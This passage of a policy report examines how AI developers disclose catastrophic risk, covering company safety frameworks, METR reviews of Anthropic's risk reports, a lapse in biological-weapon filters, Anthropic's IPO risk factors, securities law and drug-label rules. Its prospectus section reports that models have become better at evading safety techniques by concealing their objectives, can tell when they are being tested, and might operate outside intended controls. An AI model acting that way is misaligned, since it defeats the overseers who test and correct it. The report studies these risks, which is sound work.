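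### Could an outsider tell that a model had crossed one?

A model reaches OpenAI's second CBRN tier if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Fixing the year is a good idea because a baseline of current tools would rise with every new search engine and rival model, and a model might never cross the threshold however dangerous it became.

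To test this, an outsider would have to compare novices who have the model with novices who have only 2021 tools. The researcher couldn't let either group finish the real task, so they would have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Suppose 20% of the novices with the model complete these tasks and 12% of the others do (invented figures). OpenAI would still decide whether a difference of eight percentage points is "meaningful". The tier also describes what the model could do without refusals, but the researcher would be testing the public version, which refuses many of the relevant requests.

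An announcement from OpenAI that a model had crossed a threshold would not prove that it had, either. The company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. That caution is sensible, but the public learns from it only that OpenAI was unsure.

Outsiders have had similar trouble with Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* used public evidence to assess Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold. That conclusion rests mostly on sessions in which experts and non-experts probed the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. Readers of the system card can see the testers' conclusions but cannot rerun the sessions.

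Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D is easier to test, because part of it is a number. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Progress must reach "double the rate" that the company would otherwise expect, and also double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If better algorithms and more computing power together make a year's progress worth a ninefold increase in scale, a year at the doubled rate is worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

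In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's best estimate there was slightly below two and, if anything, too high, but that it still considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

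METR then made its own estimate, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

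Somebody who read only the public report would have answered "no", while somebody with far more access could only have answered "perhaps". Outsiders can follow the rate of progress through public benchmarks, at least for released models, but they cannot tell how much of it comes from automation and how much from extra staff or computing power. The figure of 1.97 was still useful because METR could compare it with a threshold of two, whereas no comparable calculation is possible for "meaningful assistance". Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* story, reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of its policy.

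### Probability and residual risk

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also records the justification that the European code requires it to send to the AI Office, but the public framework describes only the procedure.

Anthropic's policy goes further by requiring a risk report to assess, for each threat model, the risk that remains after safeguards, and to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The August report rates the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. It also rates the risk from automated R&D as "low", but the company was less confident than before because its best task-based tests no longer register improvements, according to a blog post on the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report also covers Model 2, for which state law would not have required a public report. This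 unreleased model is somewhat more capable than the best one on sale and has not been through the full set of pre-release tests.

"Low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, and using words instead of numbers also makes the argument hard to check. The third of eight numbered claims in Anthropic's case on misalignment is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It rests on four supporting claims, each of which on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are reasonably independent, and it is difficult to judge from words alone how much independence the conclusion needs.

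The first risk report, which Anthropic published in February, rated the risk from automated R&D as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating, and criticised both its overall argument and its interpretation of test results.

Anthropic also wrote in the August report that its own arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" for misalignment, but that it chose "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Senior people at the company argued both ways, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This disagreement is close to level 8, where Calder's chief executive overrules the head of security. The public knows which executives approve the report and that colleagues disagreed about the rating,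 but not who objected or why.

### Safeguards that failed

The most useful disclosure in the August report concerns level 7. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even an attacker of modest ability. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logs, so nobody noticed that the filters were off.

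Anthropic then used one of its models to search every message that people had sent in those eleven months. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, but it concluded that other failures of this kind that it hasn't yet found are now more likely.

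Anthropic later revised February's rating for this category from "very low" to "low". Readers of the February report had been given a level 8 conclusion based on the assumption that a safeguard was working where it wasn't, and they could not have known this from the report. Because the reports are periodic, the company has a regular occasion to admit that it was wrong. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the reports and that such admissions changed his mind, provided Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst.

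### Redactions

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact risk reports for legal reasons, public safety, privacy or the protection of intellectual property. The company must acknowledge each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. One appendix of the February report contained only a note that it had been redacted. In August, Anthropic withheld its whole account of one incident. It had asked an instance of its model Mythos 5, with access to internal messages, documents and code, to review the draft, and it published the review. According to the review, the incident was among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models, and the company could have published an abstract version of the account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

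How much Anthropic withholds depends on the subject. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal text for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic removed nothing from the review. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

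Anthropic redacts some information to keep it from terrorists and hackers, the usual concern in debates about redaction. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), for example, withholds details of the company's current protections so as not to inform attackers. But the redactions that did most to stop outsiders from checking a conclusion protected the company's lead over its competitors. A company can defend these on safety grounds too, since faster rivals might take more risks, but it will always find that argument convenient, and the argument would not justify keeping the evidence from a regulator.

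OpenAI's framework is a summary of a longer document, so readers can't tell where something has been left out, whereas readers of Anthropic's report at least know that an incident is missing.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with lower scores for "we may consider" than for "we will". The table shows their scores for the five companies discussed here. The last row combines the highest score any of the twelve frameworks received on each criterion.

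| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best of each combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

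The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, which the researchers call aspirational. The bottom row is more damning, because a company could score three times the median by copying what its competitors already do. The combined score is highest for governance and lowest for analysing and evaluating risks. Some companies seem able to describe in detail who makes decisions, but none seems able to describe nearly as well how much risk it would accept. All twelve scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and none had published probability or severity scores for its threat models.

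Transparency has little effect on these totals because it is only one of six topics under governance. If the six had equal weight, a perfect mark for transparency would add only about four percentage points to the overall score, so a company can be much more open than its total suggests. The study also leaves out system cards and risk reports, which contain most of what the public knows about levels 5 to 8, and companies earn marks for having a threshold even if it is far too high. It predates both OpenAI's new framework and version 3 of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The outside assessments from 2026 described above review one company's reasoning and don't give scores, so it is hard to tell from them whether the industry has improved.

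METR's comparison shows a similar pattern, though it records only whether a framework contains a given element. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests, so a reassuring score from one of the other five may understate what its model can do.

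### Where the detail stops

The frameworks usually stop at level 4, where they describe a threshold in words. A system card may then add test results for a particular model. Most companies skip level 3, which makes their thresholds hard to evaluate, though Meta and xAI are partial exceptions. Anthropic is the exception at the higher levels, where it publishes an account of its failed safeguards and rates the risk that remains. At level 6, Calder reported a rise from 0.3% to 0.9% a year, but even Anthropic gives its overall ratings in words.

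## What does securities law make companies say about catastrophe?

In October 2026 Anthropic had to describe its dangers again, this time to prospective shareholders. American securities law punishes a misleading description far more heavily than any of the AI statutes. But it focuses on how a disaster would affect the investment, and a company can comply without saying how likely the disaster is.

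### The duty to warn

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For an initial public offering (IPO), the company's first such sale, the form is usually an S-1, most of which is the prospectus given to investors. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the contents of these documents, requires a section headed "Risk Factors". In it, the company discusses the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky and explains concisely how each one affects the company or its shares. The rule discourages listing generic risks that could apply to any company. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

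Item 105 doesn't require a company to give a risk's probability or say what it is doing about the risk, and SEC staff often object when a company softens a warning by describing its precautions. Calder could therefore comply at level 1 of its table, with a sentence such as "Our models could contribute to attacks on critical infrastructure, which could damage our reputation and reduce our revenue."

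A risk belongs in the prospectus only if it is "material". The Supreme Court defined the term in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute about what shareholders should have been told before they voted on the sale of their company. The lower court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The justices thought this standard was so low that companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia. They instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important or, as they also put it, that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information.

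*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, an industrial company, publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger while the talks were going on. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability weighed against its magnitude, so even doubtful merger talks can be material if the merger would transform the company. The Court gave no numerical cut-off, but a 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys a trillion-dollar company is probably material, even though a 1% chance of losing one of its warehouses is not.

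A risk can be catastrophic under the AI statutes but immaterial to an investor. Suppose Calder is a listed company worth $1 trillion. Its blackout would kill 200 people and do $2 billion of damage, which is above the $1 billion at which California's definition of catastrophic risk starts but only 0.2% of the company's value. At the residual risk that Calder accepted, 0.1 percentage points a year, the expected damage is $2 million a year. A court might still find the scenario material, because customers could leave or a regulator could force the model off the market, but the deaths would count only through effects like these.

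### The price of a misleading answer

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if the company left out a material fact that the rules required, or one that readers needed so that the rest would not mislead them. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. So are its directors, the banks that sell the shares and everyone who signed the document, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. The chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the board must all sign. (California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, by comparison, has its good-faith exemption.)

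Liability for leaving something out is unusual. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main anti-fraud rule for statements to investors covers half-truths but not pure silence. It contrasted that rule with Section 11, which covers both in registration statements. If Calder's outside evaluator had found a material danger, Calder could probably omit it from a press release on another subject, but it could not omit it from a registration statement that had to discuss material risks.

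*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) limits a company's ability to avoid liability by presenting its claims as opinions. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. But the company may still be liable if it leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court gave the example of a company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer. "We believe that the risk from our models is low" would raise the same problem if nobody had tested the models, or if the company's own testers had disagreed. This may be the most useful idea in securities law for AI, since most published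 risk ratings are opinions.

Predictions get more protection under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings. The safe harbour excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), so it would not cover "We expect our safeguards to keep pace with our models" in Calder's first prospectus. It could cover the same sentence in an annual report two years later if Calder surrounded it with specific warnings. Courts have developed a similar doctrine that does cover IPOs, so a long list of risks is useful in both documents.

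### When "could" means "did"

A company can mislead investors if it warns only of risks that may materialise when some already have. The Ninth Circuit reasoned this way in 2021 when it let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company. In March 2018 Google had discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had left users' private data exposed to outside developers for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet then stated in two interim reports that its risk factors had not materially changed, and those risk factors described privacy failures as things that could happen. Alphabet had repaired the flaw before it filed the reports, but the court let the case proceed because the exposure could still damage users' trust. The company settled in 2024 for $350 million.

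Facebook made a similar mistake. In its annual report for 2016, it warned that improper access to users' data could harm its reputation and business. Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused the data of millions of users. It paid $100 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges over the wording. In a suit by shareholders, the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2023 that the warning could mislead even if nobody yet knew whether the misuse had hurt the business. The Supreme Court heard argument in the case in November 2024 but then dismissed it without ruling, so the stricter reading binds federal courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. Other courts are more forgiving. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit treated risk factors as warnings about the future, not statements about the present.

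Many of the risks that frontier developers face have already partly come true, so a prospectus has to separate what has happened from what may happen. Anthropic seems to have done this. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people who want chemical or biological weapons. But the filing still says that the safeguards "may fail to operate as intended", although Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had by then failed to run for eleven months on its contractors' platforms. An investor would struggle to win a case on that phrase, because Anthropic had described the lapse in its August Risk Report, which made it part of the total mix of information available to investors. A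 developer that had switched its filters back on without telling anyone would be in a much worse legal position.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement to the SEC in June 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. The cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

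The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An earlier draft had about 80 pages of risk factors in a main body of 261 (31%), while the prospectus of SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, had about 38 in 277 (14%), according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The comparison is rough, because SpaceX has other businesses to describe. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, puts the risk section at 69,800 of the filing's 240,000 words, which would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute.

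While Anthropic's offering was still in preparation, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would draft a risk factor about the end of civilisation. The lawyers reported that other people were worried. The key sentence begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies build and run it without appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse it or let it operate with a lot of autonomy. Hardly anyone could sue over this sentence, because people have certainly raised these concerns and it doesn't commit Anthropic to any view about whether they are right.

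Anthropic is more direct about its own operations. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. The company tells investors that misaligned behaviour in this work could introduce flaws into its systems or into the training of later models, or lead to models operating "outside of our intended controls". This is the main threat model from its Risk Reports, condensed into a business warning. It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". In the draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic calls a model's ability to tell when testers are evaluating it a "significant limitation" on assessing safety. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible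 Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) highlights another admission, that models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place.

The passage on insurance discloses something that safety documents rarely mention. Anthropic writes that a catastrophic incident could be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," to cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company has promised to cover certain losses for some partners or customers without limit, and that its insurance didn't pay all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. So the victims of a very large disaster could not count on compensation. The public also loses a source of information, because an insurer that agreed to cover the risk would have to price it, and the premium would serve as an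 outside estimate of the kind missing at level 6.

A prospectus also has to describe who controls the company and how it expects to make money, which bears on level 8. A trust of financially disinterested members can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, but the seven co-founders will jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that its core plan is for AI to help build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Reuters found a related passage describing a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. These statements are relevant to the Risk Report's judgement that the danger from automated research is low,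 because the company has told its shareholders that stopping would leave it behind its rivals.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" in its prospectus. He objects that it mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering matter. He also thinks it understates how much it would give up for safety, to look like a normal business. Nolan calls the warnings perhaps the wildest any company has given investors. Both can be right, because Anthropic names more kinds of disaster than other companies do but is vague about how seriously it takes the worst of them.

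Its executives are more specific elsewhere. Nolan notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and a senior safety researcher at the company has given a figure above 10% for the next decade. The law did not require either number in the prospectus. Both men had already published their estimates, so a shareholder who complained of an omission would again face the objection that the information was already in the total mix of information available to investors. This is reasonable for professional investors, who follow such statements, but it means the prospectus can be milder than what the people who sign it say in interviews.

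### The share sale

The warnings did not put buyers off. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) called it the biggest public stock offering ever. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was SpaceX's $75 billion in June. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and lost much of the gain that afternoon. They were back above $110 on December 1, according to Pejic's *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026).

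Under Section 11, buyers can sue over a misleading prospectus and recover the amount by which a share has fallen below the offer price, unless the company proves that something else caused the fall. If an undisclosed danger had sent Anthropic's shares to $40, buyers could have claimed up to $43 a share, or about $42 billion (43/83 × $81.3 billion). Companies usually settle for a small fraction of the maximum, but Alphabet's $350 million settlement was still 350 times the highest penalty for one violation of SB 53.

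The share price doesn't show that investors consider the existential risk small. If everyone dies, Anthropic shares and government bonds are equally worthless, so even an investor who believed Amodei's 25% estimate could ignore extinction when choosing between them. A smaller disaster that bankrupted Anthropic but left the bonds intact would matter much more to that choice, so the materiality test works least well for extinction.

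OpenAI's prospectus is apparently not public yet. The company said in June that it had filed a confidential draft (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026). Its finance chief told staff in August that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026), but on December 4 Pejic still described the offering as only a possibility. If OpenAI goes ahead, it will normally have to publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

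### The investor's loss and everyone else's

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening and would destroy a developer worth $1 trillion and do $50 trillion of harm to others. The expected loss is $10 billion to shareholders (0.01 × $1 trillion) and $500 billion to everyone else (0.01 × $50 trillion). Investor disclosure is based on the loss to shareholders. The table varies the harm to others and holds the probability and the developer's value constant.

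| Harm to others if the event happens | Expected loss to shareholders | Expected loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| $50 trillion | $10 billion | $500 billion |

The middle column stays the same because shareholders can't lose more than the whole company. Once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt the developer, investors have no financial reason to ask whether it would kill ten thousand people or ten million, which is one of the most important questions for emergency planners.

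The same gap affects what the company does about the risk. Suppose a safeguard would cost shareholders $20 billion and remove the danger completely. It would save them an expected loss of only $10 billion, so on financial grounds they should refuse it. Counting everyone, the safeguard is worth $490 billion more than it costs (10 + 500 − 20). A perfectly honest prospectus would not change that decision, because investors would still see that the safeguard is a bad deal for them.

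Lawsuits close the gap for moderate harms by making the company pay for victims' losses. Anthropic evidently expects them. Chakravorti points out that it warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation." But if the victims of the $50 trillion disaster took over the entire company, they would recover 2% of their losses, and shareholders would still lose only the $1 trillion the company was worth.

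A better objection is that many shareholders own shares across the whole market. Anthropic has already joined a large stock index, so funds that track the index hold it alongside hundreds of other companies. If a fifth of the $50 trillion fell on other listed companies, investors who owned the whole market would face an expected loss of $100 billion on their other holdings, ten times the loss on the developer. These investors have good reason to want levels 3 to 8. Item 105 does little for them because it covers the risks of investing in this particular company.

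Chakravorti would have the company file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement" about what its products could cost other people. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Delaware law already requires such a company to report at least every two years on how it has served those people. But the report goes to shareholders, and only those with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance these interests. Chakravorti's examples are mostly everyday harms, such as a fraud algorithm that accuses innocent people and doctors who lose skills because they rely on software. His argument applies with more force to catastrophes, where the gap between the company's losses and other people's is wider. His proposal leaves open who would enforce the second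 document, and without enforcement a company could describe its good intentions instead of the risks.

### Does anyone learn from risk factors?

The SEC made risk factors compulsory in annual reports at the end of 2005, and accounting researchers have since studied whether they contain information or boilerplate. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2014) examined the first few years by counting words associated with particular kinds of risk, such as lawsuits or taxes, and comparing the counts with signs of how exposed each company had been beforehand. Riskier companies wrote more, and companies especially exposed to one kind of risk devoted a larger share of their disclosure to it. Share prices and later volatility also reflected the disclosures.

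*Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) found that markets reacted less to risk factor disclosures after the 2008 financial crisis. The length of annual reports may be part of the reason. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013, with risk factors among the main causes. Anthropic's risk section alone is longer than the median report in 2013.

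Information buried in company reports can still be valuable. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared the annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier ones. Most companies reuse last year's text, so a change tends to signal news, usually bad. An investor who bought the companies whose reports changed least and bet against those whose reports changed most would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models predict, or over 22% a year. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Most investors overlooked what the companies had disclosed, so share prices barely moved when the reports came out, then fell over the following months as the bad news arrived.

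This suggests an easy way to monitor AI developers. Anthropic's annual reports will have to cover the same risks as its prospectus, so anyone can compare the wording. If the sentence about measuring alignment changed from "may decline" to "has declined", readers would learn more from that change than from the other 69,000 words.

Specific warnings are also more useful to investors than general ones. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) used software to count names, places, dates and amounts in the risk factors of almost 15,000 annual reports, and found that markets reacted more strongly when there were more of them. Yet companies have a legal reason to make their risk factors long and generic. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) found that courts and SEC staff were less likely to fault longer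 and more standardised risk factors.

All of these studies measure success by share prices and other financial results, so they can't show whether a warning about mass casualties helps anybody prepare. No company has yet had a disaster large enough to test that.

### What carries over to AI

AI disclosure rules could easily borrow the signature requirement from securities law. A rule could require Calder's chief executive and head of security to sign the report on each new model, and make them liable for material errors unless they had investigated with reasonable care. In a share offering, this defence leads directors and banks to question staff, demand documents and record the answers. Calder's executives would have the same reason to ask why the outside evaluator got 57% when the company's own team got 46%. The head of security, who objected to the release, could also refuse to sign, and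 outsiders would notice the missing name.

Liability for half-truths and the reasoning in *Omnicare* and the Google+ case carry over too. A developer that rates its risk as "low" should have to reveal serious evidence against the rating, and one whose safeguard has failed shouldn't be able to describe failure as only a possibility. But securities law combines heavy liability with an open-ended instruction to discuss risks, and the studies show that companies have responded with enormous lists. Attaching the same liability to specific items, such as a test score, the hours testers worked or the date a filter stopped running, would leave less room for padding.

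Securities law's rules on updating disclosures would need adjusting for AI developers. Listed companies revise their risk factors in annual and interim reports, but they have no general duty to disclose every change in between. In 2023 the SEC added a faster rule for cyberattacks, giving companies four business days to report an incident after judging it material. AI developers release new models every few months and use unreleased ones internally before that, so annual disclosures would often describe models the company had already replaced. The trigger for reporting would also have to change, because an incident could threaten a power grid without threatening Calder's share price.

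Whether a developer discloses a danger under securities law also depends on how it raises money, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A private company must not defraud the people who buy its shares, but it doesn't have to publish risk factors. Anthropic had existed for more than five years before it published a prospectus, and OpenAI still hasn't published one. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, but one so large and varied that an AI incident has to be bigger to count as material than it would at a smaller company.

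Enforcement is the hardest part to copy. Investors who relied on a false statement can usually prove a loss as soon as the truth comes out and the price falls, so they can sue long before any disaster. If Calder misled the hospitals in its region about the risk of a blackout, they would have no loss that a court could measure unless the blackout happened, and by then Calder might be unable to pay. An AI disclosure law therefore needs a public enforcer that can penalise a false statement itself, with penalties that matter to a company worth a trillion dollars.

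## What do drug labels show about warning of rare, severe harm?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act against a misleading drug label before anyone is harmed. It also approves the wording of every new prescription drug's label, which is a long document written for doctors. Drug regulators have spent decades working out how to describe rare, severe harms. AI rules could copy much of how they present risk, but it would be harder to copy how they discover it, because that often depends on patients getting hurt first.

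### How a label ranks risk

The main federal rule on what a drug label contains, *21 CFR § 201.57* (2017), ranks risks in four levels and sets a standard of evidence for each.

| Rank | What belongs there | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | Serious dangers, especially of death or serious injury, that the FDA wants in a box at the top | Ordinarily clinical data, but serious toxicity in animals can be enough if there are none |
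| Contraindications | Situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit | "Known hazards and not theoretical possibilities" |
| Warnings and precautions | Clinically significant reactions and other potential hazards, with steps to prevent or manage them | Reasonable evidence that the drug is a cause, short of proof |
| Adverse reactions | The drug's overall record of unwanted effects | Some basis for believing that the drug caused them |

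The order of warnings on a drug label reflects what a doctor should do about a risk more than how strong the evidence for it is. A boxed warning can be based on animal studies alone. A contraindication, which rules the drug out for certain patients, requires an observed hazard. If a drug has no contraindications, that section must read "None".

Calder's blackout scenario would fit best under warnings and precautions, which covers hazards expected of a whole class of drugs. Calder could not list it as a contraindication, because the blackout has never happened. Under a similar rule for AI, if a rival's model had helped someone cut the power to a city, Calder would have to warn of the same danger even if nobody had ever misused Calder-3.

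The rule also governs how companies present numbers. Where possible, they give the rate of each reaction in trials next to the rate in a comparison group, such as patients on a placebo. If they can't establish comparative rates, they can sort reactions into bands such as "less than 1 in 500". European labels also define ordinary words numerically: a "rare" side effect affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. The European Union could do the same for AI developers, who can currently describe a risk as "moderate" without defining the word. This would make their estimates clearer but not more accurate, because developers would have to choose a band by judgement, whereas drug companies count cases.

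The FDA has tried to keep labels readable. The Federal Register's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006) added an opening summary called Highlights and changed the definition of an adverse reaction to make the adverse reactions section more meaningful. In Highlights, the summary of a boxed warning can't exceed 20 lines. Older FDA guidance tells companies to avoid "long and exhaustive lists" of every reported event, whereas securities law tends to reward boilerplate. Highlights also lists major recent changes to the label for at least a year. A similar list in a frontier developer's framework would spare readers from comparing two versions line by line.

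### Who controls the wording?

The company drafts the label, and the FDA approves it before the drug goes on sale. After that, a company with new evidence of a danger can add or strengthen a warning as soon as it notifies the FDA, but it generally needs the FDA's permission to weaken one. Since 2007, the FDA has also been able to order label changes.

The Supreme Court held in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that a drug's manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times", even when the FDA has approved that label. Diana Levine, a musician from Vermont, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a method called IV push. The label mentioned the danger of gangrene but did not tell doctors to avoid the method. Wyeth argued that a state court could not demand a stronger warning because the FDA had approved the label.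 The Court disagreed because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning on its own, and there was no evidence that the FDA would have refused the change.

In *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), patients sued over the osteoporosis drug Fosamax, and Merck defended the lack of an earlier warning about unusual thigh bone fractures by arguing that the FDA would have blocked it. When the FDA approved the drug in 1995, the label did not mention these fractures because the risk was still speculative. As the evidence grew, Merck asked in 2008 to add them to the label, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019). The FDA accepted an entry under adverse reactions but rejected Merck's proposed text for the warnings section. In 2011, it ordered a warning. The Supreme Court held that Merck's defence works only if the company "fully informed"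 the FDA of the reasons for the warning and the FDA told the company that it would not approve it, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of the case (2019).

Both rulings would be useful in an AI statute. If Calder showed a regulator its own score of 46% but withheld the outside evaluator's 57%, the regulator's approval should not protect it in court. The drug rule on changes would also help. California lets a developer loosen its framework first and publish the reasons up to 30 days later. Under the drug rule, Calder could lower its threshold from 40 hours to 20 immediately, but it would need approval before raising it to 100.

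### The data behind the label

A drug label is a summary that the company and the regulator have agreed on. Doctors and other outsiders can't check it without the trial data, which took much longer to become public.

In the United States, a 2007 law requires companies and universities to register most drug trials beyond the earliest stage in a public database and to report the results there, normally within a year after the trial ends. Registration makes it harder to hide a failed trial or to change the measure of success after seeing the results. But researchers at Oxford University found in 2020 that only about 41% of the trials due to report had done so on time, and the FDA had not fined anyone.

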